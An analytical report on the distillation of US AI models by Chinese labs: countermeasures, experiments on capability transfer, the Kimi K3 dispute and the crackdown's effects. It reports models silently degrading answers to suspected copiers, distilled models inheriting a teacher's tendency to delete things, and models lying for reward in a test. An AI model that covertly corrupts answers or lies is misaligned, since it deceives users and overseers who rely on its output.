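The joint US advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. Most customers would still get unaltered answers, which they wouldn't if the provider applied antidistillation sampling to everybody. A banned reseller knows at once that it needs a new account, but a copier who doesn't know about the alteration keeps paying for bad data, and one who suspects it has to spend more on checking. Checking is fairly easy for code that comes with tests, but much harder for an explanation or a grade on someone else's essay.

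Providers have already used mild forms of this. Libon and colleagues cite a leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which revealed that the API silently added made-up tool descriptions to some sessions. Anyone who recorded those sessions as training data would presumably have taught their model about tools that don't exist. (The leak also showed that Anthropic summarises the reasoning Claude does between uses of its tools.)

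In June 2026 Anthropic announced a stronger version, aimed at a different problem. According to its documentation, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted, Claude Fable 5 would become less effective at helping people develop frontier AI models, for example with training infrastructure or chip design. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It would not tell these customers, although its measures against distillation and those for biology and cybersecurity were visible to users. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", many researchers were outraged, and Anthropic withdrew the policy.

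The researchers had good reason to object. A customer who gets an error message can complain or try another provider, but one who gets a subtly worse answer may put it into a product. Even with an accurate detector, a large provider could mistakenly alter about a million answers to honest requests every day. Teams that evaluate AI models would be especially likely to be wrongly flagged, since their tests resemble distillation. They could unknowingly publish scores that were too low and mislead their readers.

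Altering answers is easiest to justify when a provider already has strong evidence tying an account to a particular lab, such as metadata that matches named staff. A classifier flag isn't enough, and even good evidence about a reseller's account may not be, since students and small firms can use the same account. In doubtful cases, a provider could send requests to a weaker model and tell the customer, so that a copier would gain less and an honest customer could ask why.

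## How much capability does copying transfer?

US officials and the companies they accuse disagree sharply about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called it the "critical core" of the six Chinese companies' development work, judging mainly by how large and well organised the campaigns were. They also called DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

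On 21 July Moonshot's head of business, Huang Zhenxin, credited Kimi K3 to three of the company's own inventions, according to *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. One is a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training), which he said lets a model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens as it otherwise would from 40 trillion. The others are an attention mechanism for long tasks and a better way of passing information between the model's layers. None of this rules out distillation, which affects what the training data contains, while an optimiser affects how much the model learns from that data.

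Even Anthropic, the main accuser, credits Chinese labs' progress to their talent and to loopholes in US export controls as well as to distillation.

### What the experiments found

Early attempts mostly copied a model's style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on as much as 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the results about as good as ChatGPT's. But targeted tests showed that the imitation models had hardly closed the gap with ChatGPT on tasks the training data didn't cover well. Their answers sounded confident and well organised but got facts wrong. Starting from a better base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

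Reasoning traces changed the picture. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
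| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student scored far below R1 on the competition problems but still beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, which got 9.3% in DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples, and it reached only 47% on AIME. For a model of this size, copying a stronger model's reasoning worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

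DeepSeek had full access to its own model's traces. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tests American models as teachers, with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B as the student. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the student scored under 1% before training and 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone. After training on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, it scored between 52% and 55%. The traces added much less on the harder MATH set, where the student scored 12% to 16% with them and 11% with answers alone.

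The jump on GSM8K is less impressive than it looks, because Meta's own chat version of the same model scores about 78% on that test, though under different conditions. The student model probably had most of the ability already and needed training to use it.

This would also explain why very few examples can be enough. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Gemini model and selected 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on those 1,000 raised its AIME score from 27% to 50%. Using all 59,000 raised it to 53%, while a random 1,000 raised it to only 37%. AIME has just 30 problems, so the difference between 50% and 53% is a single problem, but 58,000 extra examples should have raised the score by more than that.

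Agent skills seem to transfer too, though the measured gains are modest. In *ActionOPD* (2026), Qwen models of 4 and 8 billion parameters learned from stronger models' decisions in simulated environments. Their average score on four benchmarks not used in training rose by 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points. The larger student did better, and so did students of the stronger teacher. That teacher was a DeepSeek model, so the method works across model families, which copying Claude would require.

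### Can a student pass its teacher?

The White House said in its April 2026 memo that covertly distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as an example.

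Copying has limits for small students. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) studies a method in which the student writes its own attempts and learns from the teacher's feedback on them. In all 27 comparisons, the trained student succeeded on a single attempt less often than the untrained student succeeded at least once in many attempts. Training made the student more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but barely changed which problems it could solve at all. In one comparison, the student lost the ability to solve 11 problems and gained only 3, and in another it lost 22 and gained only 9.

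A larger student can learn more from the same teacher. The teacher in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) is a system that calls a model between 3 and 85 times on each problem. A student with 1.7 billion parameters never matched it, whatever the data mix or training length, but one with 4 billion outperformed it. More calls nearly always improved the teacher but had no clear effect on the smaller student. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also reports students that outscore their teachers on many tests, but it studies pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which is very different from fine-tuning on a rival's API answers.

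A student model can outperform its teacher partly because the lab training it can discard the teacher's mistakes. Suppose Claude solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time. If a lab asks three times and keeps only answers that pass a test, it gets a correct answer for about 94% of the problems (1 − 0.4³). The student then learns from more accurate answers than Claude typically gives, and the lab can add reinforcement learning afterwards. Interconnects points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. So copying does not in itself keep a follower behind, and the size and quality of the follower's base model probably matter more.

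### Do the safeguards come too?

Anthropic says its research found that distillation can give "significant uplift" in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the accused labs collected. It also says that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about either, and that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to the distilled model.

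Anthropic has not published the student models, the number of exchanges, the scores or any comparison group, so "significant" could mean three points or thirty. The claim about dangerous skills especially needs a comparison. If 1,000 maths traces can bring out ability that a base model already has, traces from an ordinary open model might bring out much of the same knowledge of biology, and little of the gain would then be specific to Claude.

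The claim about safeguards is easier to believe. Refusals don't help a student model learn to code, so a distiller has good reason to delete them from the data. CAISI (the US government's AI testing centre) and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks. That is consistent with the claim, but a developer can also leave out such safeguards without having distilled anything.

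Copying can transfer a model's unsafe behaviors even though it doesn't transfer its safeguards. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models acquired a teacher model's tendency to delete things. An 8-billion-parameter student deleted things 35.5% of the time, up from 1.2% before distillation, though separate training runs ranged from 9% to 60%. For a 32-billion-parameter student, the rate rose from 6.6% to 22.8%.

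Honesty is harder to trace to copying. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (2026) describes an experiment that offered models a reward for lying. With no instructions about identity, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 lied in 63% to 69% of trials, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 lied in about 1%, much like Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. If both companies distilled Claude, as Anthropic alleges, then either only Kimi picked up Claude's honesty that way or Moonshot trained Kimi to be honest separately.

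### What the largest campaign would have cost

Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba but has not said how long they were. The table shows what Claude's answers would have cost at three assumed average lengths. It uses both the list price of Claude Opus 4.6 at launch, $25 per million output tokens, and the grey-market rate of about a tenth of that.

| Output tokens per exchange | Total output | At list price | At a tenth of list price |
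|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 151 billion | $3.8 million | $0.4 million |
| 5,000 | 755 billion | $18.9 million | $1.9 million |
| 10,000 | 1.5 trillion | $37.8 million | $3.8 million |

These figures leave out the text that Alibaba sent to Claude, which could easily have doubled the bill.

At 5,000 tokens each, the campaign's outputs would total 755 billion tokens, far more than anyone is known to have used for fine-tuning. The reasoning dataset OpenThoughts 3 has about 10 billion tokens, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, and Tülu 3, a general fine-tuning set from 2024, has about 500 million. Epoch AI estimates that the R1 distillation used roughly 4 billion. But the campaign's total would be only 2% of the roughly 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

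The price looks low next to the hundreds of millions of dollars that *Adversarial Distillation* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) gives for a leading training run today. It is more than three times DeepSeek's $5.6 million, but that figure covers only a final training run.

Copying is also cheap compared with paying people. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that Western labs distil too, but from human experts, whom they pay through firms such as Scale and Mercor to write out solutions. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also prefers distilling from models because it is far cheaper. At list price, each of Alibaba's exchanges would have cost about 12 cents. If an expert charged an illustrative $50 for a worked solution, the same $18.9 million would buy about 380,000 solutions.

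### Does more copying make a better model?

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that distillation must be paying off, because otherwise these well-run companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error". But at 12 cents an exchange, or about one cent through a reseller, copying would be worth doing even if it helped only slightly, so the argument doesn't show that it helps much. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Kimi K3*, says much the same of Moonshot.

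The strength of the companies' models also doesn't track how much they allegedly copied. Anthropic's count of alleged copying by Alibaba is more than six times its count for Moonshot and over 40 times its count for Zhipu. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 took the lead among open-weight models in June 2026, and Moonshot's K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5 in July, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* (2026). But three days after K3, Alibaba released a preview of Qwen3.8-Max, which it claims is second only to Fable 5. If that is right, the company accused of the most copying also has one of the strongest models.

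Three companies are too few to settle this, especially since the counts cover different periods and include only exchanges with Claude. Some of the exchanges also came too late to have contributed to the models. Anthropic's count for Moonshot runs to the end of July, two weeks after K3's launch.

There are better reasons to distrust volume as a measure of how much capability was copied. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) that fine-tuning sets have typically held about a million prompts, and that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be about 150 times as many. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. OpenThoughts reports that QwQ-32B, a fairly small Qwen model, was a better teacher than R1, although R1 scored higher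 on tests.

Grades might transfer even more capability than good examples. A lab with 150,000 of Claude's grades, about the number of exchanges in DeepSeek's February campaign, could train its own model to grade the way Claude does. That model could then score hundreds of millions of attempts without querying Claude again. Lambert thinks DeepSeek may have been doing something like this but doubts it had much effect, because there were so few samples and model-written grades are messy.

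If a modest number of exchanges is enough to transfer capability, the defences look weaker than their percentage reductions suggest. A 99% cut to Alibaba's campaign would still leave 1.5 million exchanges, more than the 1.2 million prompts in OpenThoughts 3. Anthropic's statement that fewer exchanges would be enough also supports this.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July the White House's Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5, to build K3. Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

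Xian has a good point about Fable, because two weeks is far too short to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch, though it might allow some late fine-tuning. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3, while Mowshowitz thinks much of the distilled material came from Fable. Anthropic's September report gives the US government little support here. It says only one distillation case involved Fable, and the only one it describes is Zhipu's, which failed.

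But the joke does not address Anthropic's main allegation, that Moonshot collected more than 23 million exchanges between May and July, mainly from the older Opus models. Moonshot would have had much of that data in time to train K3.

K3's behaviour suggests that its training data contained text from or about Claude. In the persona experiment, it introduced itself as Claude in 4 of 10 trials on 17 July. By 20 July it had stopped, apparently because Moonshot had fixed the problem. A study by Ryan Greenblatt found that K3 could reproduce the dated names of particular Claude versions, which Claude models don't use for themselves. That is suggestive, but programmers often put those names in public code, so K3 may have learned them there.

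K3 doesn't write much like Claude. In the lying tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" 88% of the time, compared with 11% for K3. Greenblatt thought K3's hidden reasoning looked more like that of OpenAI's models.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) suggests that K3 does well on general tests and poorly on hacking because Moonshot trained it mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent work. That is possible, but Moonshot may instead have spent less effort on hacking. The think tank similarly objects to treating Chinese models' strength in science and coding as evidence of distillation, since a company short of chips would prioritize those subjects anyway.

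K3 also topped a coding leaderboard run by Arena, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Arena's chief executive told The Information that this challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. Mowshowitz thinks K3's benchmark scores overstate its ability, and that it is about as good as one would expect from its size. He thinks distillation clearly explains some of K3's capability but nowhere near all of it, which seems the best reading of the public evidence.

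### Estimates of the overall contribution

People who train models tend to think copying adds fairly little capability. Beren says that distilled data mostly gives a model a start, and that the big gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek showed in 2025 that a large model could learn to reason without that start, though less efficiently. Lambert argues that distillation matters less each year as labs put more of their computing power into reinforcement learning. Neither Beren nor Lambert is neutral, since Beren's company, Zyphra, distils from other companies' models and Lambert builds open models.

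Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. The answer depended heavily on the test, with savings of several times on GPQA and more than a hundred times on MATH. Olmo 3 matched or beat the best open models of its size with six times fewer tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a lab needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but by less than the tenfold it would need to catch up with the leaders.

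The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models, as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips. This comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, which also says that the US has about 16 times China's computing power. The two figures fit together if capability rises by the same amount each time computing power doubles:

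share of the gap closed = log 4 ÷ log 16 = 1/2

By the same formula, a threefold to fivefold saving would close 48% to 70% of Epoch's tenfold gap, so the two estimates roughly agree.

These estimates may also share a weakness. 80,000 Hours says that computing power alone should put China about 13 months behind, twice its actual lag, and attributes the difference to distillation. This method credits distillation with everything that chips can't explain, including good engineering and ideas taken from published papers, so the result is closer to an upper limit on distillation's contribution.

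Measuring directly how much capability copying transfers would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. The Center for a New American Security points out that outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and that the two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A smaller experiment could still help a lot. Anthropic has already distilled its own models for research, and it could publish the resulting models' scores alongside those of a model trained on an open model's answers.

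## Has the crackdown slowed the followers?

The crackdown has probably slowed at least two Chinese developers, though the only evidence so far is a few anonymous accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI began acting much more aggressively against distillation in September 2026. If rivals owe much of their progress to copying, their new models should have started to arrive late or disappoint since then. Anthropic estimates that it cut the harvested data by 90 to 99%, but that doesn't show whether rivals slowed down, because a lab might already have had enough data or found more elsewhere.

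### The reported delays

Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (The Business Times, 26 November). One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Another source said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot too. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters.

Accounts from about three unnamed people are weak evidence. But anyone who says the safeguards slowed a lab is also admitting that the lab was distilling, and insiders have little reason to invent that. However, a lab that is late for other reasons might blame American restrictions.

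According to an internal DeepSeek estimate reported by The Information on 25 November, the company is three to six months behind the best American models and would be nine months behind if distilling them became completely impossible. The story, summarised by the Korean broadcaster SBS, attributes the estimate to one source. On those figures, distillation cuts a nine-month gap by between a third and two-thirds, which fits the Institute for Progress's estimate of about half. Nobody has published the method behind DeepSeek's estimate, and distillation is still far from completely blocked.

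Chinese developers also told The Information that when their questions look like distillation, some American models give shallower answers or their questions are passed to a weaker model. They said some OpenAI models also get worse when one account asks too much in an hour. An overloaded service could behave in much the same way. Employees said that capturing a top model's full reasoning was becoming almost impossible.

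The followers have kept releasing new models. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, and in October Moonshot and DeepSeek released upgrades, Kimi K3.1 Pro and a new version of V4.1-Flash. Both upgrades relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to another report by The Information, relayed in NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*. None of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters about it. If the report is right, both labs learned from one of the strongest American models, but they may have collected the data before the crackdown took hold. Astra's original protections were also much weaker than its successor's, so these releases don't show whether the newer protections work.

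Labs can also keep training on what they collected earlier. Anthropic attributes nearly 200 million exchanges to Chinese developers, and all the campaigns it has counted date from July or earlier. The effects of a crackdown in September would therefore take a while to show up in finished models.

### The new computing rule

A US rule on rented computing power has made the test harder to interpret. Chinese companies couldn't import advanced Nvidia chips, so they had been renting them in overseas data centres. The Commerce Department announced on 16 November that such arrangements would need a licence if they exceeded roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips in size, and the rule took effect on 19 November. Operators that already provided the service have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

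| Reported effect | Before or after the rule? | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 misses November | Mostly before | Partly safeguards against distillation |
| Safeguards slow Moonshot's development | No dates given | Safeguards |
| GLM-5.5 slips to early 2027 or later | Forecast | The computing rule |
| Moonshot's release interval doubles to a year or more | Forecast | Complete loss of overseas computing |
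| DeepSeek's gap grows to nine months | Forecast | Complete block on distillation |
| Chinese model development stalls in general | Both | Safeguards and chips together |

GLM-5.5's missed date is the best evidence that the crackdown has had an effect. But the rule was only a week old when Reuters published, so it could hardly have caused most of the delay to a model that takes months to train. Reuters' source also blamed the safeguards only in part. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the existing model that Zhipu built GLM-5.4 on, and a jump of that size could easily cause delays by itself. The delay may also be short, since the source said Zhipu hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year.

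Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, isn't late yet. The company released K2.5 in January and K3 in July, so at that pace K4 would be due around January 2027. One person estimates mid-2027, but that depends on what happens to the computing power Moonshot rents. Moonshot has been trying to rent more in Europe, but the rule covers data centres there too.

Companies may have changed their plans before the rule applied to them. In the week it took effect, The Information reported that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Some of the gloomiest comments also come from people facing both problems at once. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company told The Information "we're finished" and said many colleagues wanted to leave model training.

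Press reports have already confused the effects of the safeguards with those of the chip rule. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites Reuters as saying that reduced access to chips caused Zhipu's delay. But Reuters' source had blamed the safeguards for part of the existing delay and said the chip rule might cause a further one.

### How far behind are the followers?

The reports of delay would be more convincing if tests showed the gap widening. Epoch AI tracks the gap with an index that combines many tests, and CAISI (2026) measured it for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's first comparison of open-weight and closed models, published in July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware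 also quotes a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment.

| Measured by | Period or date | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and US models | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 on average |
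| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | About 8 |
| Tveit Ihle | Before mid-June 2026 | Chinese and US models, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Tveit Ihle | Before mid-June 2026 | Chinese and US models, private tests | 8 to 10 |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 |
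| Barry | By November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 |

None of these figures covers a model trained entirely after the crackdown began. They also differ from one another by more than the effect DeepSeek predicts.

The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models from two months earlier. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that had never been public. On those tests, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Compared with GPT-5.5, V4 Pro scored 97% to 100% on a public maths exam, but 44% to 78% on an unpublished programming test. Tveit Ihle found the same pattern across Chinese models and thinks the labs may be unintentionally tuning their models to the tests.

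CAISI combines its tests with a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, and looks up when American models reached the follower's ability. Because the fit accounts for difficulty, hard tasks can separate models that all score in the nineties on easy ones.

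The gap also varies by skill. In the British tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short hacking tasks but about seven months behind in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In the same simulation, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best US models reached step 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Followers seem weakest on long tasks, though the institute treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

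Turning scores into months adds more uncertainty. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It was therefore eight or five months behind, depending on which of the two one compares it with. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's progress and measure the distance between the lines, which can change the answer considerably. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at both 8 points and four months, but by its own trend of 14 points a year, the leaders would take about seven months to gain 8 points.

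Chinese models' scores fell sharply on an index published by Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, but this may not mean that the followers have slowed. In August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60, three points behind Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis changed its method in between, and Tom's Hardware says Chinese models did somewhat worse on the new tests. American models also improved sharply, and a better American model widens the gap the day it comes out, even if the followers are improving as fast as ever.

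A gap in months moves much more slowly. If the leaders keep a steady pace and a follower improves at a fraction f of that pace, then after t months a gap of G months becomes

G + (1 − f) × t

Only three months passed between the start of September and the start of December, so a lab that was six months behind in September could be nine months behind now only if it had made no progress. At three-quarters of the leaders' pace, it would be 6.75 months behind, a change too small for any current method to detect. At that pace, it would take a year to fall nine months behind.

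DeepSeek's forecast is also hard to check without knowing how DeepSeek measures the gap. In April, before the crackdown, CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind, so a nine-month gap on CAISI's measure would be only one month wider. On Epoch AI's measure, nine months would be more than double this year's average.

### Moving to another teacher

A follower that loses access to one provider's model can turn to another's. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on copying Claude Fable's hacking skills and switched to less well-defended American models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the resulting model, GLM-5.3, can build complete cyberattacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, but they also quote CAISI, which judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

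Withholding a model from the public didn't keep others from gaining similar skills for long either. About five months before Fasano and colleagues wrote, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build such attacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil it. Zhipu still got a model with strong skills of the same kind, though it may not match Mythos Preview.

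The same thing now seems to be happening across the industry. Reuters' source said that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. In December, The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported a rush by Chinese developers to Google's latest models. *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of that story, says that Google DeepMind has seen a sharp rise in unusual demand and is banning suspicious accounts. Google had not commented publicly.

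How much a provider's defences slow a follower depends on the next best model the follower can copy. Suppose provider A has the best model, B's is one month behind A's, and C's is five months behind A's.

| Providers that block copying | Best teacher left | How far behind A's model |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | 0 months |
| A | B | 1 month |
| A and B | C | 5 months |

If A acts alone, it protects its own model, but the follower copies more from B instead and is delayed by only a month. When B adds its own defences, the follower is delayed by another four months. If C's model is no better than the follower's own, the follower has little to gain from copying it, so A and B have protected the whole industry even though C did nothing.

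C is stronger in reality than in the example. Tom's Hardware's November ranking puts OpenAI, Google and Meta all ahead of the best Chinese model, so followers could still gain a lot by copying Gemini or Meta's models. The months in the example are only a rough guide, because the strongest model isn't always the best one to copy, and a provider may lead in one skill and trail in another. If only one company's model has a skill, that company can protect it without the others' help, at least until another company catches up.

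### Other ways to adapt

The sale of transcripts is hard to stop when the original conversations came from legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). But the transcripts contain only the reasoning that the provider showed the customer.

**Open-weight teachers** run on the follower's own machines, so no provider can monitor their use. American companies use them too. According to the same article, Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The best open-weight model is now Moonshot's own K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot can't catch up with the leaders this way, but weaker Chinese labs can catch up with Moonshot. And if one lab gets past the restrictions on a leading American model and publishes the weights of the model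 it trains, every other lab can use that model as a teacher.

**A lab's own reinforcement learning** can work without a teacher model's reasoning. GLM-5.3 gained seven points over GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's older index within a few months. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), the simplest explanation is that Zhipu is very good at what it does. Zhipu keeps that skill no matter what American providers block.

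Labs also combine their own training with help from American models. SBS reports that Chinese companies have in-house distillation teams that are trying new methods. In one, an American model repeatedly reviews answers from the lab's own model and suggests corrections. As with grading, hiding the American model's reasoning does little to prevent this.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has banned the distillation of other companies' models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, announced the ban at a staff meeting, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with Washington. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason, that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly ever let ByteDance pull ahead. If that is right, a crackdown that pushes other labs to develop their own methods could slow them now but make them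 stronger competitors later.

### What would show a lasting slowdown

The most useful evidence would be the gap in months between leaders and followers, measured on the same private tests over several releases. If the crackdown has only delayed the followers, the gap should grow for a while and shrink again once GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 come out. If DeepSeek is right and the block becomes complete, the gap should grow by a few months and then level off. A gap that keeps growing would be a much bigger change, because it would mean the followers are improving more slowly than the leaders did.

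Comparing ByteDance with Moonshot and Zhipu could help show whether any slowdown comes from the safeguards or the chip rule. All three face the same chip rule, but if the ban holds, ByteDance does not distill outside models, so the safeguards should not slow it. The safeguards are the likelier cause if Moonshot and Zhipu lose ground to ByteDance as well as to the Americans, while the chip rule is likelier if all three fall behind the Americans together. The comparison is rough because ByteDance is a far larger company.

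The timing of any slowdown should also help identify its cause. A slowdown that is clear before 17 February, while existing data-centre operators still have time to get licences, would point to the safeguards. One that begins later and mostly affects labs that rent computing overseas, as Moonshot does, would point to the chip rule. Google's response gives another test. If Chinese releases get noticeably weaker a few months after Google tightens its defences, the labs had been depending on Gemini. If they don't, the labs have either found another model to copy or learned to manage without one.

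## What do models of technology races predict?

Monitoring API traffic makes copying harder, so a leader's advantage lasts longer. It also gives the leader information about its rivals that they don't have about the leader. Economists and political scientists have modelled both effects, though mostly for patents, missiles or a hypothetical final AI system. Either effect can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on assumptions that can be compared with conditions in the AI industry.

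### What a longer lead is worth

Suppose a new ability earns its developer $100 million a month until a follower copies it. If copying takes six months, the ability earns $600 million. If copying takes nine months, the lag DeepSeek reportedly expects without distillation, it earns $900 million, or 50% more.

The leading developer can use the extra three months for safety work. Suppose releasing the model at once carries a 25% chance of an accident that wipes out all the profit. A month of testing halves that chance but uses up a month of the lead.

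| Time before a follower copies | Expected profit if released at once | Expected profit after a month of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.75 × $600 million = $450 million | 0.875 × $500 million = $437.5 million |
| Nine months | 0.75 × $900 million = $675 million | 0.875 × $800 million = $700 million |

With a six-month lead, the developer earns more by skipping the test. With nine months, it earns more by testing.

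But the same three months also give labs more reason to move fast. In a simple example, two leading labs have an equal chance of reaching the ability first, and the winner gets the whole profit. One of them can raise its chance from 50% to 60% by spending $75 million on extra computing power. Those ten percentage points are worth $60 million if the prize is $600 million and $90 million if it is $900 million, so the lab buys the computing power only in the second case. Its rival faces the same choice. If both spend the money, each has a 50% chance again and the ability arrives sooner.

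The effect of making copying harder depends on whom the leader is racing. A follower that relies entirely on copying can't start until the model is on sale, so a month of testing delays the leader's nine months of profit without shortening them. A lab doing its own research keeps working during that month. Harder copying therefore gives a leader reason to take its time if its rivals only copy, but to rush if they are other leaders doing their own research.

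The effect of a longer lead also depends on who bears the harm from an accident. If most of the harm falls on other people and the developer keeps its profit, each month of testing costs the developer $100 million whether its lead is six months or nine, so the longer lead doesn't improve safety. A bigger prize can hasten research only if extra spending speeds it up, which may not happen when chips or good researchers are scarce.

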